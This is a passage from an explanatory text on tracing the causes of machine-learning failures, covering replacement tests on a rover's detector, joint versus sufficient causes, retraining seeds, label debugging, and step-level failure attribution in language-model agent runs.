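| Nothing | The fault was temporary, such as a flipped bit that a restart cleared | The miss is repeatable | Minutes |
| Scene: they photograph the man again with a clean lens | Dirt on the lens contributed | Dirt was not the only obstacle | An evening and a patient volunteer |
| Preparation: they feed in the untrimmed picture | The trimming contributed | Inconclusive | A few hours |
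| Execution: they use a reference computer and the archived weights | The rover's computer or its copy of the weights is faulty | The rover computed the score correctly | An hour |
| Delivery: they remove the threshold and read the score | The score is well above that of the empty pavement, so the threshold contributed | The score is no higher than that of the empty pavement, so the threshold is not to blame | Minutes |
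| Mapping: they retrain the network on changed data | The data may have contributed | The change in the data was not enough | Days of computing, several times over |

The tests that take the least effort should come first, wherever they fall in the signal path, but each has pitfalls. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would catch the man, but lowering it to zero would also catch him and would keep the rover from ever moving. The engineers therefore need the score for the same pavement without him, which is 0.04 here, and the number of other empty pavements that score above 0.3.

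They must load the reference computer with weights from the release archive, because weights copied from the rover may contain a flipped bit. They can then run the rover's copy on the same computer. If only that copy gives the low score, the fault is in the rover's memory and not in its processor.

A high score on the untrimmed picture is good evidence that the trimming caused the error, but a low score doesn't rule it out, because the network was trained only on trimmed pictures and may handle any other kind badly. A new photograph taken with a clean lens would also differ from the original in the light, the man's coat and his exact posture, so the engineers should take one photograph with the dirt still on the lens, then clean the lens and take another.

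A Japanese patent for a train's forward camera, *Device and method for supporting the determination of causes* (Maeda, Goda and Nagamine, 2026), describes a device that runs similar tests in a fixed order. When the model has overlooked an obstacle in a picture, the device first tries the picture with different camera settings, then compares the picture's features with those of the training images, and finally trains other types of model on those same images to see whether any of them finds the obstacle. It can stop after either of the first two steps.

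The middle step examines the training images without replacing anything, so it can show that crouching people are rare among them, but not that their rarity contributed to the wrong output. The last step trains a new model with a different structure, which also changes the random starting weights. Retraining a model of the original type would separate their effects, but the patent's claims don't include it.

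### Two sufficient causes, or two joint ones

Even a well-run replacement test can mislead if the wrong output had more than one cause. Suppose the lens is smeared (S) and the network is poor at recognising crouching people (P).

If the smear is thick enough to hide the man, and the network would miss him even in a clear picture, either cause is sufficient by itself. The miss is then S + P, with two minimal cut sets, {S} and {P}. If the smear only blurs him, and the network would recognise him in a clear picture, the miss requires both causes and is S · P, with the single minimal cut set {S, P}.

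| What the engineers replace | Two sufficient causes | Two joint causes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Missed | Missed |
| The lens | Missed | Reported |
| The network | Missed | Reported |
| Both | Reported | Reported |

If the lens fault and the network fault are each sufficient to cause the miss, fixing only one leaves the miss in place, and a hasty engineer wrongly rules out both. If the miss requires both faults, fixing either one removes it, so the people responsible for the lens and the people responsible for training can each demonstrate a cure, and each may believe they have found the cause. In terms of the tree, the miss disappears only when the engineers have removed at least one event from every cut set that was present.

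Testing every combination would avoid the problem, but five elements have 32 combinations. Reversing the procedure as well takes fewer tests. The engineers replace all five elements, confirm that the channel now reports the man, and put the original elements back one at a time. If the smeared lens alone brings the miss back, the smear is sufficient to cause it. The same applies to the old network. If the miss returns only when both are back, they are joint causes.

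When the causes are joint, we can choose which to repair on practical grounds. Cleaning the lens takes a minute, but the miss will recur the next time the lens is smeared. A better network would also help detect people who are blurred for other reasons.

### One retraining proves little

The random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training images, so retraining with a different seed produces a different network. Suppose the camera channel missed a woman with an umbrella in the rain. The engineers add rainy images and retrain, and the new detector reports her. To find out whether the added images caused the improvement, they retrain ten times on the old images and ten times with the rainy ones added, using a new seed each time.

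| Training images | Woman reported | Woman missed |
|---|---|---|
| Old images only | 4 | 6 |
| Old images and rainy images | 9 | 1 |

Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce such a split. If the rainy images made no difference, the 13 successes would fall at random among the 20 networks. The probability that nine or more of them land in the second group is

p = [C(10, 9) · C(10, 4) + C(10, 10) · C(10, 3)] / C(20, 13) = 2,220 / 77,520 ≈ 0.03

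where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This one-sided value counts only results in favour of the rainy images. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles it to about 0.06, just above the customary limit of 0.05. So even 20 training runs give only moderately strong evidence.

A single success is far weaker evidence, because training on the old images also succeeds 40% of the time. Suppose the engineers initially considered two possibilities equally likely: the rainy images raise the success rate to 90%, or they have no effect. After one success with the rainy images, the probability that they help is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 69%. With 20 runs per group and the same proportions of successes, the two-sided p falls to about 0.002, but this takes 40 training runs.

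The table also shows that bad luck in training contributed to the original miss, since changing only the seed often fixes it. The shortage of rainy images can still be the more important cause. If the observed rates are accurate, 60 of 100 networks trained on the old images would miss the woman, but only 10 would miss her with the rainy images added. The rainy images would therefore have prevented at least 50 of those 60 misses.

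The second group also had more training images, and the larger number alone could explain any improvement. In the Luxembourg experiments with clusters, randomly chosen new images brought much of the improvement. The engineers need a third group, trained with the same number of additional dry images, before they can attribute the second group's improvement to rain in the training images.

### Tracing a miss to training examples

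If the engineers suspect the labels, they also want to know which ones are wrong. *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (Chakarov, Nori and colleagues, 2016) describes a developer whose classifier separates vehicles from animals. A mistake in her script labelled all five cars in her training set "animal", so the classifier also classifies a new car as an animal. She corrects one label and retrains, but the classifier still gets the new car wrong. Correcting several labels at once helps, but with thousands of examples she can't try every subset.

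This is the trap of sufficient causes on a larger scale. Chakarov and colleagues compare it to an election that one side wins by 56 votes to 45. No single voter decided the result, but each of the 56 could have decided it if some of the others had voted differently. Their tool, PSI, applies this idea to labels by considering many alternative labellings of the training set and measuring how often changing one label would change the classifier's answer. The score is based on the "probability of sufficiency" from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Retraining for every labelling would take too long, so PSI approximates the result with intermediate values from the original training run.

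Chakarov and colleagues tested PSI by giving 10% of the training examples wrong labels. In one collection, they marked every review containing a certain word as negative. Of the labels that PSI then picked out, 58% were wrong when the classifier used logistic regression and 100% when it used decision trees, compared with 10% for labels picked at random. Changing the labels that PSI picked reduced the decision trees' error rate from 26% to 21%. The rate had been 18% before the researchers tampered with the labels.

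PSI did much worse with random label errors in data that was already hard for the classifiers to separate. Only 11% and 18% of the labels it picked were actually wrong, hardly better than chance. The added errors had barely changed the classifiers' outputs, so there was little effect to trace.

The experiments did not include neural networks. For those, a common later approach is influence functions, which estimate how an output would shift if training gave slightly less weight to one example. This avoids retraining, but an engineer who looks at examples one at a time can still overlook fifty similar mislabelled images because each has only a small influence.

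Both approaches rank only examples in the training set. If the set contains no crouching people, all its labels may be correct, and the ranking can't include the missing images.

### Moving the camera to separate the causes

A robot that has to react while moving cannot wait for a replacement test in the laboratory. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compare possible causes during operation. In the paper's simulation, a spacecraft with a single camera navigates near an asteroid. Its position estimate can go wrong because the scene moves too fast, the camera is damaged, or the view contains too little to recognise.

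The method relies on six image checks, such as the number of recognisable points and the sharpness. Han and colleagues simulate what these checks would show under each possible fault, using 30 scenarios per fault. They then compare the predictions with the actual readings r and update the weight wᵢ of each fault i:

new wᵢ = wᵢ · P(r given i) / Σⱼ wⱼ · P(r given j)

The spacecraft can also turn to help distinguish between possible faults. A search program looks for the rotation under which those faults would produce the most different readings, with a penalty for leaving the planned path.

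The rover could use the same method to tell whether a grey blotch is a smear or a bin, by rolling a little to one side. A smear stays in the same place in the picture, whereas a bin shifts. In this example, both explanations start with a weight of 0.5, and the blotch stays in place with probability 0.95 if it is a smear and 0.05 if it is a bin. If the blotch hasn't moved after one roll, the weight of the smear explanation rises to 0.95.

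In the simulation, every method, including simple fixed thresholds, identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds. When the faults were mild, only the version that chose its own rotations identified the right one. Random rotations didn't, so the benefit came from choosing informative movements rather than from movement alone.

Han and colleagues assume that only one fault is present at a time and that it is one of the three on the list. This rules out joint and sufficient causes by definition, but for the rover, a smear and an unfamiliar posture can easily coincide.

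### Which step made the agent fail?

Language-model agents work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a web browser. When the task fails, developers want to know which step was responsible. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. This definition describes a replacement test, but they didn't run it. For their benchmark, Who&When, three experts read the logs of 184 failed runs and judged what a correction would have done. This took 84 hours, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations.

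Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, look for the decisive step with and without the correct answer to the task. The table shows the percentage of times it named the same step as the experts, for teams of agents built by an algorithm and for one team built by hand.

| Method | Algorithm-built, answer given | Algorithm-built, no answer | Hand-built, answer given | Hand-built, no answer |
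|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 12.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| One step at a time | 25.5 | 15.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving of the log | 24.0 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Giving the model the correct answer improved its naming of the responsible agent in every comparison. For naming the step, the correct answer improved the results greatly in two comparisons, made them slightly worse in two and made no difference in one, although Zhang and colleagues write that it helped in every case. More importantly, even with the correct answer, which is a perfect oracle for the outcome of the task, the best method found the step only one time in four.

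Newer models haven't changed this much. In *DeFA* (2026), the step-by-step method found the exact step in 22% to 27% of the Who&When cases with three different models, and came within three steps in about 60%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found no consistent improvement with larger or more capable models. According to *VERSE* (2026), reading a log reveals the kind of failure far more reliably than the step.

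*CoEvo-RSI* (2026), on the other hand, describes the task as nearly solved for the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro, a larger successor. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's developers planted errors in successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, which produced 12,326 cases. The labels therefore rest on actual interventions. But planted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that give them away. On another benchmark, which mixes planted and natural errors, a classifier that reads one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 only because it did better on the planted ones. High scores on planted errors are therefore weak evidence about natural failures.

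*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) criticises work that defines a cause by what would happen after a correction but has a model guess the result from the log. *DoVer* (2025) had already tested each suspicion by making an edit and rerunning the agents. Like retraining, a rerun needs a control. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), replay reproduces only the steps before the edit, and the later steps run afresh and could turn out differently even without the edit. In one of the seven configurations in *MASIF* (2026), where agents solved maths problems, restarting failed runs with the original step unchanged rescued 42.1% of them. Correcting the step brought no clear additional benefit, but an engineer who tested only the corrected step would have credited the correction.

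Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build this control into the score. Their agents handle refunds, orders and stock in the simulated back office of an online shop. A language model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The test program restores the exact state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue, five times in all. It does the same five times with the agent's original action. The score is

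causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, with 51.3 points on 62 failures, but the differences between the models were too small to rank them. Restarting with the original action succeeded 27.7% of the time at a random step, but only about 4.5% of the time at the steps Grok 4.7 chose. This is probably because restarting before the mistake gives the agent a chance to avoid it, while replaying the mistaken action preserves it. A fair control therefore has to restart at the same step as the repair.

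One of the failures shows that a single "correct" step can be too strict a standard. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries but did not send a complete email about it. Nine of the models replaced the email at step 43, after which the agent succeeded in four or five out of five attempts, up from one with the original action. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, after which it succeeded in three out of five attempts, up from none. Both repairs work, as they would with joint causes, but a benchmark with one labelled step would mark one of them as wrong. GPT-6 Astra came eighth by causal repair but would have come first if the models had been ranked by agreement with the step that the others chose most often.

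For 5 of the 62 failures, none of the models produced a repair. Two mistakes in the same run, each sufficient to cause the failure, would have this effect because the rules allow only one replacement, but Canale and Soulis don't establish whether that was the reason. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) tries to handle interacting steps with Shapley values, which divide an effect among several contributors by averaging over the orders in which they could be added. So far, it has been validated only on synthetic cases with known causes.

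In all these tests, the model is told that the run failed. Canale and Soulis also had five models monitor runs live, without telling them which would fail, and let each model replace one action. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it diagnosed the 62 failures afterwards, but only 30.6 when it monitored the same runs live. Three other models that took both tests showed no clear difference. The live task was harder in other ways too, since the models saw only the beginning of each run and could act only before irreversible steps such as refunds. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early by having the agent read another document, after which the agent could still make the same mistake.
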